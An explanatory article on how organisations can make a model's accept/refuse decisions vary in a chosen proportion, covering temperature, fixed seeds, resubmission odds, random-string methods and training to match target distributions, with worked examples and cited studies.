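# Making a model's decisions vary across people: sampling, fixed seeds and resubmission

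## What it means for a model's decisions to vary on purpose

Organisations use machine-learning models to make decisions about people, such as whether to interview a job applicant or approve a loan. Human staff would disagree with one another on some of these decisions, so two similar applicants could get different answers. A single model deciding every case tends to give both the same answer. Several methods can restore a chosen amount of variation, but anyone using them has to account for rejected applicants who resubmit the same application.

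Suppose a model screens 1,000 near-identical applications for a training programme. Human reviewers dividing the work would accept about 30% of them, or 300 people. The model accepts all of them or none, depending on which side of its cut-off this kind of application falls. A refusal is defensible for any one application, so the difference is visible only in the total.

Real systems come close to this. The hiring vendor pymetrics scored each job applicant between 0 and 1 and, by its standard rule, recommended those above 0.5, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues report in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026). Decision models, a newer class of products, return a probability for each option instead of text. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) repeated identical requests to five such services and got the same choice each time on 96–100% of 50 test questions. Chat-style language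 models keep giving one answer even when the request asks for a 70/30 split. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-4o did this in all 200 calls.

### Target, probability and draw

All of these are forced choices, meaning the model must pick one option from a fixed set, here accept or refuse. The target distribution is the share of decisions that should go to each option, which in the running example is 30% accept and 70% refuse. It can come from past human decisions, or the deployer (the organisation that uses the model to decide) can set it by policy.

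*Demographic Pluralism* (2026), a study of survey answers in different countries, uses the term "majority-default collapse" for a model that concentrates its probability on one option even though many people chose others. In one example, no option had more than 30% of the human answers, but a directly prompted model still concentrated on one. The study counts a question as divided only if the most popular answer has 60% or less. The running example, with 70% refusals, would therefore count as consensus, but 300 people would still lose an acceptance if the model collapsed to refusal.

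To hit the target, the deployer needs two numbers for each application. The acceptance probability p is the chance of a yes that the policy assigns to it. The draw u is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The model accepts the application if u is below p. A draw falls below 0.3 three times in ten, so if p is 0.3 for all 1,000 applicants and each gets a separate draw, the model accepts 300 on average, and between 270 and 330 in about 19 batches out of 20. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) write p as a function that maps each application to a number from 0 to 1, and one of the rules they study compares that number with a random threshold. The pymetrics cut-off also compares p with u, but with u set to 0.5 for every applicant.

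A model's score is different from p, though the two are easy to confuse. A score of 0.3 might be an estimate that the applicant has a 30% chance of finishing the programme. Using that score as p is a policy decision. A deployer could instead set p = 0.3 for every application in the middle of the range, and p = 0 or p = 1 for the clear cases.

### Between people, and within one person

The target of 30% concerns how answers differ between people. It leaves open what happens when one person applies twice.

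Suppose an applicant's draw u is 0.62, which means a refusal when p = 0.3, and she sends the identical application again the next day. A system with fresh draws takes a new u for every submission, so if the new one is 0.18, she is accepted. A system with a fixed draw keeps one u per person and decision, so her draw is still 0.62 and she is refused again. Both systems accept about 300 of the 1,000 first submissions, so an audit of those submissions could not distinguish them.

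Human reviewers' decisions vary both between people and between one person's repeated submissions. A second reviewer may disagree with the first, and *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) cites evidence that judges disagree with their own past decisions on similar cases. A deployer who matches a model's mix of decisions to that of human reviewers can keep the variation between people and remove the variation within one person's submissions, which is the only kind that gives that person a reason to send the same thing again.

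But people need different draws. If a single u decided the whole batch, each applicant would have a 30% chance beforehand, but all 1,000 would get the same answer.

### Measuring the distance from the target

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute gaps between two sets of shares. A TV of 0 means the shares match exactly, and 1 means they don't overlap at all. Suppose the target is to accept 30% of people and refuse 70%. If the screening model refuses everyone, both gaps are 0.3, so TV is half of 0.6, or 0.3. If it accepts everyone, both gaps are 0.7 and TV is 0.7. With only two options, TV equals the gap in the acceptance share.

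Even a perfect sampler rarely matches its target exactly. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) therefore reports excess TV, which is the measured total variation distance (TV) minus the average TV of a perfect sampler with the same number of draws. The correction matters most in small batches. Suppose the model accepts 40% of applications where the target is 30%, a TV of 0.10. Over 20 applications, a perfect sampler would average about 0.08, so the excess is 0.02 and there is little reason to suspect a fault. Over 1,000 applications, it would average about 0.01, so the excess is 0.09. Chance also produces more TV when there are more options, so raw TV isn't comparable between a five-option question and a yes-or-no question.

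TV depends only on the totals. A model that accepted the first 300 names in the alphabet would have a TV of 0. It also covers one deployer at a time, while many people apply to several. For them the relevant figure is the systemic rejection rate, the share of applicants whom every deployer they applied to refused. (Jain and colleagues use the name "systemic exclusion rate".)

Suppose four deployers screen the same 1,000 applicants, and each accepts an applicant with probability p = 0.3. If the deployers draw independently, an applicant has a 0.7⁴, or 24%, chance of being rejected by all four. If they all use the same model and cut-off, and this kind of application falls below the cut-off, that chance is 100%. If they share one random draw u per person, it is 70%, because all four reject everyone with u above 0.3. Each deployer still accepts about 30% of applicants in that case. So each person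 needs a separate fixed draw for each decision.

Bommasani and colleagues measure how often applicants are rejected for every position they apply for. They compare this rate with a baseline in which each position keeps its own rejection rate but rejections are independent across positions. Of the people who applied for four positions, the pymetrics models rejected 10% for all four. Of those who applied for ten, the models rejected 4% for all ten. Both figures are above the baseline.

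Researchers disagree about how much a shared algorithm is to blame for exclusion. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) considers firms that each hire the top-ranked candidate among those still available. When one firm refuses a candidate, the next may still hire them, because the pool has changed. The paper argues that, without evidence to the contrary, there is no reason to expect separate algorithms to lower unemployment substantially. This argument depends on there being a fixed number of places to fill. A screening model with a cut-off has no fixed number of places, so the people it refuses are not reconsidered as others are accepted.

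### What resubmission does to the shares

Resubmission means sending an application again after a refusal, either unchanged, edited or under a new identity. Take the unchanged case with fresh draws. The chance of a refusal on any one submission is 1 − p. The draws are independent, so the chance of k refusals in a row is (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one yes in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 0.3, three tries give 66% and five give 83%.

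| Tries (k) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 84% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 94% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 99% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Retrying also shrinks the gap between stronger and weaker applications. On a single try, an application with p = 0.6 has twice the chance of one with p = 0.3, but after five tries their chances are 99% and 83%. Even a tiny p offers no protection when retrying is easy. Wu and colleagues observe that a random classifier with 99% accuracy on each case will probably err within a few hundred attempts. With p = 0.01 in the formula, the chance of at least one success in 300 tries is 95%.

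Peer review has the same structure, with noisy reviewers in place of a random number generator. Mu (2025), in *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review*, models a journal that lets authors challenge a rejection and then evaluates the paper again without regard to its first verdict. The total acceptance rate is p + s(1 − p)p, where s is 1 for an author who challenges and 0 for one who does not. With s = 1, this is the two-try case of the formula. A challenge has a cost, and authors know how good their papers are, so they challenge only if p is at least as large as the cost (counting a publication as worth 1). The journal can therefore set the cost so that only authors with strong papers challenge, and Mu finds that allowing challenges brings the result closer to the ideal. This depends on applicants having different values of p. In the running example everyone has p = 0.3, so a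 fee would sort applicants by what they can afford.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, drop the limit on retries. In their basic model, authors know the quality of their paper and learn nothing from a rejection, so anyone who submits keeps submitting until the paper gets in. A conference that sets its bar at the quality it wants usually ends up with papers below that quality. It has to announce a higher bar to get the quality it wants, and Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the announced bar and the desired quality the resubmission gap.

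A deployer could make the same repair by lowering p until the final share is 30%, but applicants who retry would still have a better chance than those who don't. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants apply once and the other half try up to five times, stopping at the first yes. At p = 0.3, the one-time applicants get about 150 acceptances and the persistent ones about 416. The final share is 57%, a TV of 0.27, which is nearly as far from the target as the model that refused everyone. The deployer could not see this from a log of submissions, because the 1,000 people send in about 1,890 applications and the model accepts 30% of those, as designed. Lowering p to about 0.12 brings the total back to 300 people, but a one-time applicant then has a 12% chance and a persistent one 48%, with identical applications.

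Persistence may also differ between groups. *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence* (Bapna, Benson and Funk, 2021) reports a field experiment with 7,837 rejected candidates at a staffing company in India. Women were less likely than men to apply for another position afterwards, but women who were told that other candidates were a closer match applied again at rates similar to men's. The later openings were mostly for other jobs, so this is indirect evidence about retrying the same decision. If the pattern carries over, fresh draws would admit more men than women from two groups of equal size with equal p.

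With a fixed draw, submitting the same thing many times gives the same 30% chance as submitting it once. People may still change their result by editing the submission or using a new identity. An edit that raises p from 0.3 to 0.4 changes the answer for everyone whose u lies between those values, about 100 of the 1,000, and a new name that the system takes for a new person brings a new u. Conferences have tried milder ways of taking past submissions into account, such as capping resubmissions or requiring past reviews to accompany the paper. Zhang and colleagues find that these measures mainly reduce the reviewing load, sometimes only marginally, while keeping quality about the same, but they tested this only in a simple model where papers are either good or bad.

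### Reasons for and against the spread

A deployer might want decisions to vary because a cut-off treats an uncertain score as if it were certain, so it makes its mistakes on the same people every time. Jain and colleagues argue that people with similar claims to a scarce good should each have some chance at it, and that this argument is stronger when several deciders rely on similar models. They reject ordinary human inconsistency as a substitute because social bias can concentrate its bad outcomes on marginalised groups. On this view, it may be reasonable to copy the reviewers' 30% total even if it is not reasonable to copy how they chose the 300 people.

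The objection to varying decisions is that similar people get different treatment. With p = 0.3 and independent draws, 42% of pairs of identical applicants receive opposite answers (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Wu and colleagues use a standard called metric fairness, which limits how differently two people can be treated based on how different they are. Fresh draws can meet that standard in the probabilities, since identical applicants have the same p, but their answers can still differ. Randomising is even harder to defend when the cases are very different. Jain and colleagues adapt an objection from the philosopher Brad Hooker that it would be very unfair if a patient with a 1% chance of survival won a kidney by lottery over a patient with a 99% chance. They also rule out randomising criminal justice, where each defendant's case has to be decided on its own merits.

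### The designs

The available designs differ in where the randomness comes from and how long it lasts. Sampling temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities from which a language model picks each word, so a higher value may spread repeated answers over more of the options. Further training can teach a model to make the random choice itself, as Arabi and colleagues attempt. A persona panel assigns each case to one of several prompts or models, each representing a different kind of human judge. In a weighted lottery, the model only scores the cases, and a separate random selection gives stronger ones a higher chance. Hashing the application computes u from the contents of the file, so identical files always get the same answer. A keyed hash of identity computes u from the applicant's identity and a secret key, so the draw stays the same when the file changes.

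## Sampling temperature: asking a model for a 70/30 split

Temperature is the easiest of these designs to try, since on many services it is one number in the request. A deployer who wants a chat model to accept 30% of applicants can write the target into the prompt, raise the temperature and count the answers. With most of the models researchers have tested, the share accepted is far from the target. Much of the gap is explained by how temperature changes the probabilities of the model's answers.

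### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling software converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which z is a token's logit and T is the temperature:

P(token) = exp(z / T) / (sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. The network contains no randomness. It determines the probabilities, which correspond to p, and the software supplies the draw u.

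At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower T widens the gaps between logits, so the most likely token gets a larger share of the probability, and a higher T narrows them. At T = 0, by convention, the software always picks the most likely token. As T grows without limit, all tokens approach the same probability.

Suppose the model answers a forced choice with one token, "accept" or "refuse", and ignore all other tokens for now. Let q be the probability of whichever option leads, and let the gap be its logit minus the other option's. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum:

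q / (1 − q) = exp(gap / T)

Taking logarithms and solving for T gives

T = gap / ln(q / (1 − q))

For a 70/30 split, ln(0.7/0.3) is 0.847, so T has to be about 1.18 times the gap. If the gap is 14 in favor of refusal, T has to be about 16.5. OpenAI's API (the interface software uses to send requests to a model) allows a temperature of at most 2. At T = 2 the odds are exp(7), or about 1,100 to 1, so refusal still has a probability of about 99.9%. In the running example, the model would accept about one of the 1,000 applicants instead of 300.

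| Gap | T needed for 70/30 | Leader's share at T = 1 | At T = 2 | At T = 16.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.0 | 70% | 60% | 51% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 88% | 73% | 53% |
| 6.5 | 7.7 | 99.8% | 96% | 60% |
| 14 | 16.5 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 70% |
| 28 | 33 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 85% |

### Stating the target in the prompt

A gap of 14 is close to what Jang and colleagues measured in gpt-4o. They ran seven tests at T = 1, with 200 calls per target. Each test stated a target distribution and asked for a single outcome per call. In the 70/30 test, the model gave the same answer in all 200 calls.

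| Stated target | What gpt-4o returned |
|---|---|
| Always 5 | 5 in every call |
| A 70%, B 30% | A in every call |
| 5 in 70% of calls, 4 in 30% | 5 in every call |
| Three options at 50%, 30% and 20% | 98%, 2% and 1% (rounded) |
| 1 and 5 at 50% each, never 2, 3 or 4 | 1 in every call |
| Five options at 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% | The first option in every call |
| 1 to 5 in equal shares | One number in 94% of calls |

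The instruction did affect the output. The model never used the forbidden numbers 2, 3 and 4, and when the researchers reversed the first split to 30/70, all 200 answers changed from A to B. In effect, the percentages only determined which answer the model repeated.

Differences between the log-probabilities of the leading tokens equal the differences between their logits. By this measure, A led B by 6.5 with no target in the prompt and by 14.75 with the 70/30 target. Asking for the split therefore more than doubled the gap and raised the temperature needed for a 70/30 split from about 8 to about 17. For the three-way target, the gap was only 3.75, which gives odds of about 43 to 1 at T = 1 and fits the observed 98% and 2%. For the five-way target, it was more than 16, so the first two options would need a temperature of at least 56 to reach their 40:30 ratio.

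Better prompts helped little. Jang and colleagues tried seven alternatives, which included telling the model its measured error, naming the bias outright and showing it 20 examples in the right proportions. Averaged over five targets, TV stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. On the 70/30 target, six of the seven left it at 0.30. Naming the bias cut it to 0.125, but the same prompt made the results worse on two of the five-option targets. (The model could describe the distributions accurately when asked for percentages, which matters for designs that make the draw elsewhere.)

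One of the seven prompts asked the model to name a number u between 0 and 1 and then give the option whose range contains it, as a deployer's software would. On the 70/30 target, the model applied the rule correctly in every call, but its values of u averaged 0.46 and all lay between 0.23 and 0.65. The model never answered B because that required a u above 0.70.

Plain requests for random choices showed the same problem. Asked for a whole number from 1 to 100, gpt-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it returned 7 in 97% of calls. It answered heads in 85% of coin flips and gave G in 47% of requests for a random letter.

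Some newer models do better, though unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used 59 of the numbers from 1 to 100, and its most common choice, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. On the 70/30 target it gave its most common answer 77% of the time, and in a separate run its TV was 0.13. On the 50/30/20 target, however, it gave one answer in about 95% of calls, so a deployer who tested only the 70/30 target might wrongly conclude that the problem was nearly gone. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 every time when picking a number, and gave the same answer in all of its 70/30 calls. Across five newer models and five targets, plain sampling missed the target by a TV of more than 0.20 in 21 of 25 combinations.

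### How training widens the gap

A base model has been pretrained only to predict text, and instruction tuning trains it further to follow instructions. Jang and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. From the base to the tuned version, the average TV over five targets rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. The base models were also unreliable, and all three missed both of the uneven five-option targets by more than 0.20.

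The instruction-tuned Llama model was an exception on the 70/30 target. Its TV was 0.02, about what a perfect sampler would show by chance in 200 calls, while its base version had a TV of 0.15. But when asked to flip a fair coin, the tuned model gave the same side about 91% of the time. Its gap on the 70/30 question happened to suit T = 1, so its accuracy there doesn't predict its accuracy on other questions.

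The base models in this comparison had three worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models had none, so the prompts might explain part of the gap. In another experiment, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and added varying amounts of the difference between a tuned model's parameters and its base model's to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the average TV was 0.20 with none of the difference added, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125%. Over the same range, the average probability of the leading answer rose from 59% to 95%.

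Average TV rose with each training stage of OLMo 2, whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage. It was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after fine-tuning on example answers, 0.41 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. More training in general does not seem to be the cause, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pretraining on trillions of tokens without instructions, scored 0.17 against 0.20 for the base model it started from.

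Jang and colleagues suggest that rewarding single answers selects for the collapse, and a small calculation makes this plausible. Suppose 70% of human raters prefer A and 30% prefer B, and the model earns one point when its answer matches a random rater's preference. Always answering A earns 0.70 points on average. Answering A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time earns 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. A model that reproduces the disagreement among raters therefore scores worse than one that ignores it. The experiments do not isolate which part of the training causes the collapse, because each OLMo stage builds on the one before and the comparisons with base models cover only small models. Even so, the results make changing the training a natural remedy to try.

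### Limits that remain when the gap is small

Even with moderate logit gaps and an API that allows any temperature, a deployer can't reach some targets, because temperature never changes which option is more likely. If the model leans towards acceptance for all 1,000 applicants and the target is 30%, raising T lowers the acceptance share from 100% towards 50%, but never below it. The best available outcome is about 500 acceptances, a TV of 0.20. A 50/50 target would need an infinite temperature unless the two logits are already equal.

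With more than two options, temperature can set only one ratio. In the test that asked for 1 and 5 equally often and no other numbers, a temperature high enough to produce more 5s would also produce more of the forbidden numbers.

Applications also differ in their gaps, while T is usually the same for all of them. At T = 16.5, an applicant whose refusal leads by 14 has a 30% chance of acceptance, compared with 47% for a lead of 2 and 15% for a lead of 28. This lottery gives better odds to applicants with smaller gaps, which might be reasonable if the gaps measured how strong each application was, but nothing guarantees that they do. In gpt-4o, a sentence about percentages moved the gap by more than 8, although what was being decided did not change. The deployer also cannot reserve p = 0 for clear refusals, even if a policy requires it, because every finite gap leaves some chance of acceptance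 at any temperature above zero.

A deployer who knows the p they want for an application can decide it by comparing p with a random number, so they don't need to compute a separate T from each application's gap.

High temperatures also produce more invalid answers, because T applies to every token in the vocabulary. If 100,000 other tokens each have a logit 30 below the leading option's, their combined chance is about one in 100 million at T = 1 and 3% at T = 2. At T = 16.5, only about one answer in 11,000 would be "accept" or "refuse". Real logits are less uniform than this, but raising T still makes unlikely tokens more likely. A deployer who controls the sampling software can block every token that does not belong to a valid option, which removes the invalid answers but does not solve the problem of unequal gaps. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares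 several methods of this kind.

The formula above assumes that the decision is the first thing the model writes. Many models now reason first, and temperature then affects every token of the reasoning. The reasoning may make one option almost certain before the model states its decision, in which case most of the variation comes from earlier sampled tokens that led the reasoning toward that option. No single gap determines the acceptance probability, which is an average over all the reasoning the model might write. The deployer can estimate it only by running the same application many times.

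Errors also accumulate over a long output. If a higher temperature adds a 0.1% chance of a stray token at each step, a one-token answer is nearly safe, but 1,000 tokens of reasoning have a 63% chance of containing at least one. Many stray tokens would be harmless, but some could change a fact about the applicant that the rest of the argument depends on.

### What temperature does to simulated survey answers

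Opinion surveys are a convenient test of this because researchers can compare a model's answers with the shares that real people gave. Researchers have used models as simulated respondents for a few years. The standard method is to give the model a short description of a person and treat each call as one draw from the answers such a person might give. In sweeps from 2025 and 2026, changing the temperature affected the amount of disagreement among answers much less than that assumption suggests.

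Jang and colleagues varied T for gpt-4o on 13 questions from US opinion surveys, with 100 simulated respondents per question. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) used 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. It tested Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, prompted with a description of a demographic group, and OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions fine-tuned on posts from such groups. The paper's distance measure also runs from 0 to 1, but on rating scales it penalizes answers that are slightly off less than answers that are far off.

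In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave each model a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had it fill in another. They then compared the correlation between the two questionnaires in the simulated data with the correlation among real people.

| Model | Temperature | Measure of error | Error, lowest to highest T |
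|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 0.7 to 1.5 | TV of answer shares | 0.490 to 0.463 |
| Phi-3 with group descriptions | 0.6 to 1.0 | Distance between answer shares | 0.235 to 0.213 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.6 to 1.0 | Distance between answer shares | 0.223 to 0.192 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 to 1.4 | Error in correlations | 0.406 to 0.473 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 to 1.2 | Error in correlations | 0.254 to 0.363 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.8 to 1.2 | Error in correlations | 0.228 to 0.314 |

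Where a higher temperature brought the shares closer to the human ones, the gain was 0.02 to 0.03 and most of the error remained. Williams and colleagues also saw a marked rise in invalid answers, especially from OpinionGPT, so they chose T = 0.9 as a compromise. In the main results, 5–6% of the answers from Phi-3 with group descriptions were invalid, as were up to 14% of OpinionGPT's, compared with at most 3% among the real respondents in any group. Even at T = 0.9, Phi-3 gave the same answer in every valid sample on 6 to 17 of the 193 questions, depending on the group.

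Changing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect than changing the temperature. When Williams and colleagues reversed the response scales, the average answer moved by about a fifth of the scale. A deployer who uses temperature to get variation should therefore check whether the model's preference for "accept" or "refuse" depends on which word comes first in the prompt.

Ahnert and colleagues varied temperature together with top-k, which limits sampling to the k most likely tokens. They tested three medium-sized models with three ways of getting an answer. The match with human shares improved for two of the models when the software allowed only valid options, and otherwise stayed mostly the same. In their wider comparison of 32 million simulated answers to political surveys, reasoning before the answer did not consistently improve the match and sometimes made it worse. There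 is no sign in that comparison that reasoning restores the missing variation, though it does not isolate the effect of temperature on reasoning.

In Lee and Wang's study, every increase in temperature worsened the match for all three models. The samples were small, with six pairs of questionnaires and 40 respondents for each pair. An error in correlations doesn't directly measure shares, but it is relevant to who gets which answer, which TV doesn't measure. Random noise in each answer can weaken the connection between the information the model has about a person and how it answers for them. Similarly, a screening model at a high temperature could come closer to 30% acceptances while its decisions depended less on the applications.

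Lee and Wang also found that giving a model information about a person produced variation in its answers that changing the temperature did not. Without this information, Llama 3.1 70B concentrated on a few answers at every temperature they tried. They measured the spread of answers in bits, on a scale from 0 for identical answers to 2.32 for five equally common ones. The model's answers had a spread of 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for real people's. Giving the model one person's answers to another questionnaire raised its spread to 2.01 bits with no change in temperature. This is of limited use to a deployer who receives 1,000 near-identical applications, because the added variation comes from differences between people.

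### Models without a temperature setting

Some recent models do not let users set a temperature. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many developers, lists temperature, top-k and top-p among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports. Top-p limits sampling to the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Sonnet 4.6 supported all three settings and Sonnet 5 ignores them. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set temperature or top-p, but not both.

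A request through OpenRouter that sets T = 1.5 for Sonnet 5 still succeeds, but the setting has no effect. A deployer who tuned the temperature on Sonnet 4.6 and then switched to Sonnet 5 would see no error message, although the share of acceptances could change a lot. They would have to count the decisions to notice the shift.

Other changes make it harder to get a decision in a single token. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, every response from that model can start with blocks of reasoning. Forcing a model to use a tool is a common way to get a decision in a fixed format, but Opus 5.5 rejects requests that do this. With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, whoever runs the model still controls the sampling. A deployer who wants to rely on temperature therefore has more reason to use an open-weight model, and should retest the shares after every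 change of model.

### Retrying against a temperature

Sampling with temperature normally uses new random numbers for each submission, so an applicant can get a different answer by resubmitting the same file. The chance of this depends on how much the model's answers vary. If the logit for refusal is 14 higher than the logit for acceptance, the chance of acceptance at T = 1 is less than one in a million, and even 1,000 submissions give less than a 0.1% chance of at least one acceptance. At T = 2, ten submissions give about a 0.9% chance. Resubmitting an unchanged file to the collapsed model almost never changes the result, because the model lacks the variation that the deployer wanted.

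If a model refuses 77% of the time, which is how often GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer on the 70/30 target, an applicant has a 54% chance of at least one acceptance in three tries and a 73% chance in five. If a deployer tuned the temperature so that the model accepted exactly 30% of first submissions, the chance after five tries would rise to 83%, so matching the target makes resubmitting more effective.

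A real pool would contain both kinds of applicant. At T = 1, someone whose refusal leads by 2 has a 12% chance of acceptance on the first try and a 47% chance of at least one acceptance in five tries, while someone whose refusal leads by 14 gains almost nothing by resubmitting. Applicants cannot see their gaps, so they all have a reason to try again, but resubmitting mainly helps those who were already close to acceptance.

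A deployer who runs the model can fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that identical requests get identical answers. But using the same seed for every request in effect gives the whole batch the same random draw, u. Giving each applicant a separate seed avoids this, but even a small edit to an applicant's file can change the logits. If the model reasons before answering, the edit can also change the whole text it generates, which in effect gives the applicant a new draw.

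## Teaching a model to draw its own random choices

A seed controls which random numbers the sampling software uses, but a model that gives refusal a probability of 99.9% will refuse under almost every seed. To change how often the model refuses, a deployer can write a prompt that has it generate something random and compute its answer from that, or further training can make the model's probabilities match whatever shares the prompt states. Both methods have produced nearly exact splits in some tests and poor ones in others.

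### A random string and a remainder

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) state the target in the prompt and tell the model to write a complex random string first, then work out its choice from the whole string. The model decides how to do the calculation, and the method needs no access to the temperature setting.

One common method is to add up the characters in a string the model writes. Computers store each character as a number, so k is 107, 7 is 55 and Q is 81. Suppose the target is 30% acceptances and the model writes k7Q. The sum is 243, and dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If remainders of 0 to 2 mean accept and 3 to 9 mean refuse, the applicant is refused. If the model had written k7P, the sum would be 242, the remainder would be 2 and the applicant would be accepted. The remainder divided by 10 serves as the draw u, in steps of a tenth.

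Real strings are longer. In one published example, the reasoning model deepseek-r1 had to return heads 30% of the time and wrote a string of 31 characters. For each character, it multiplied a running number by 256, added the character's code and kept the last two digits. It correctly arrived at 29, which is below 30, so it answered heads. The model used this kind of calculation more often when the target probabilities were unequal, and simple addition more often when they were equal.

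### Why a longer string helps

A model that writes strings has favorite characters, just as it has favorite numbers. Adding many characters together can cancel this bias, and Misaki and Akiba prove a limit on what remains. Suppose the model picks each of n characters independently and then divides the sum by M. Let d be the TV between one character's remainder and an even spread over all M remainders. If d is the same for every character, the remainder of the sum is away from an even spread by at most

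½ × √(M − 1) × (2d)^n

With M = 10 and d = 0.2, the limit is 0.015 for five characters and below 0.0002 for ten. If d is 0.5 or more, extra characters don't lower the limit. Uneven targets need no separate proof, because a model that should accept 30% of the time can assign three of ten equally likely remainders to acceptance. The full theorem has another term for random variation in a finite number of draws, which affects even a perfect sampler.

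Language models choose each character based on the earlier ones, so independence is a strong assumption. Another theorem in the paper doesn't assume independence, but it requires every possible character to have at least some minimum probability at every position. It also assumes that the rule for turning strings into numbers is chosen at random from a suitable family. With 94 possible characters, a minimum probability of 0.1% each and ten remainders, the average error is at most 0.07 for strings of 32 characters and 0.003 for strings of 64.

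Actual strings may not meet these conditions. Both coin-flip strings printed in the paper repeat the same pattern of lower-case letter, capital, digit and symbol. If the model nearly always follows this pattern, other characters have almost no chance of appearing where a digit is due. Addition can still work, since the ten digits leave ten different remainders when divided by 10, but the theorem for dependent characters no longer applies. The support for the method therefore comes from measured shares.

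### How close the models came

Misaki and Akiba ran ten batches of 100 calls for each model and target. The comparison prompt also asked the model to reason before answering, so the main difference was the string. The nine-option target gave one option 36% and the others 8% each.

| Model | 30/70: TV without string | With string | 10/20/70: without | With | Nine options: without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
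| deepseek-v3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.300 | 0.112 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| gpt-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.297 | 0.099 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.299 | 0.143 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.294 | 0.035 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| deepseek-r1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.212 | 0.059 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Software random generator | 0.040 | | 0.048 | | 0.128 | |

The last row shows what chance alone produces in 100 draws. QwQ-32B and deepseek-r1 were about as good as a random number generator. On the 30/70 target, gpt-4o had an excess TV of about 0.07. In a typical batch of 100 applicants, gpt-4o would miss the intended 30 acceptances by about 11, compared with 30 without the string. This is a large improvement, but a deployer who needs the right share would still notice the error.

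### Why one score for the whole group fails

Training can correct the probabilities directly, so the model doesn't need a string or arithmetic. Arabi and colleagues start from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same prompt many times, and a reward function scores each answer. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

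This works for mathematics, where each answer is right or wrong, but when the task is to accept 30% of the time, a single "accept" is neither right nor wrong. Scoring the whole group by how close its proportion of "accept" answers is to 30% gives every answer in the group the same score. Subtracting the group's average then leaves zero for every answer, so the model learns nothing. In a ten-step trial, the training signal was zero at every step.

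Arabi and colleagues also split 256 answers into four groups and compared the groups' scores. This gives only a weak signal, because an "accept" in a high-scoring group gets credit even if the group already has too many accepts. On most of the training targets, the median TV started and ended at 0.55.

### The witness advantage

Their solution gives each answer its own score:

A = 2 × (q − f)

Here q is the target probability of the answer, and f is the fraction of the *other* answers in the group that match it. The score is positive for answers that are too rare and negative for answers that are too common. The name comes from the witness function, a statistical tool that shows where two distributions differ.

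In this example, the target is 70% refusals and 30% acceptances, and a group of ten answers contains nine refusals and one acceptance. Each refusal matches eight of the other nine answers, so A = 2 × (0.7 − 0.89) = −0.38. The acceptance matches none of the others, so A = 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. The average over the group is −0.28. Subtracting it gives each refusal an advantage of −0.10 and the acceptance an advantage of 0.88, so the update raises the probability of acceptance.

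Averaged over many groups, these updates move the model towards the target. Subtracting the average also pulls the model slightly towards the more common answer. This pull hardly matters with the 64 answers per group that Arabi and colleagues used, where the best split for a 70/30 target is 70.3/29.7.

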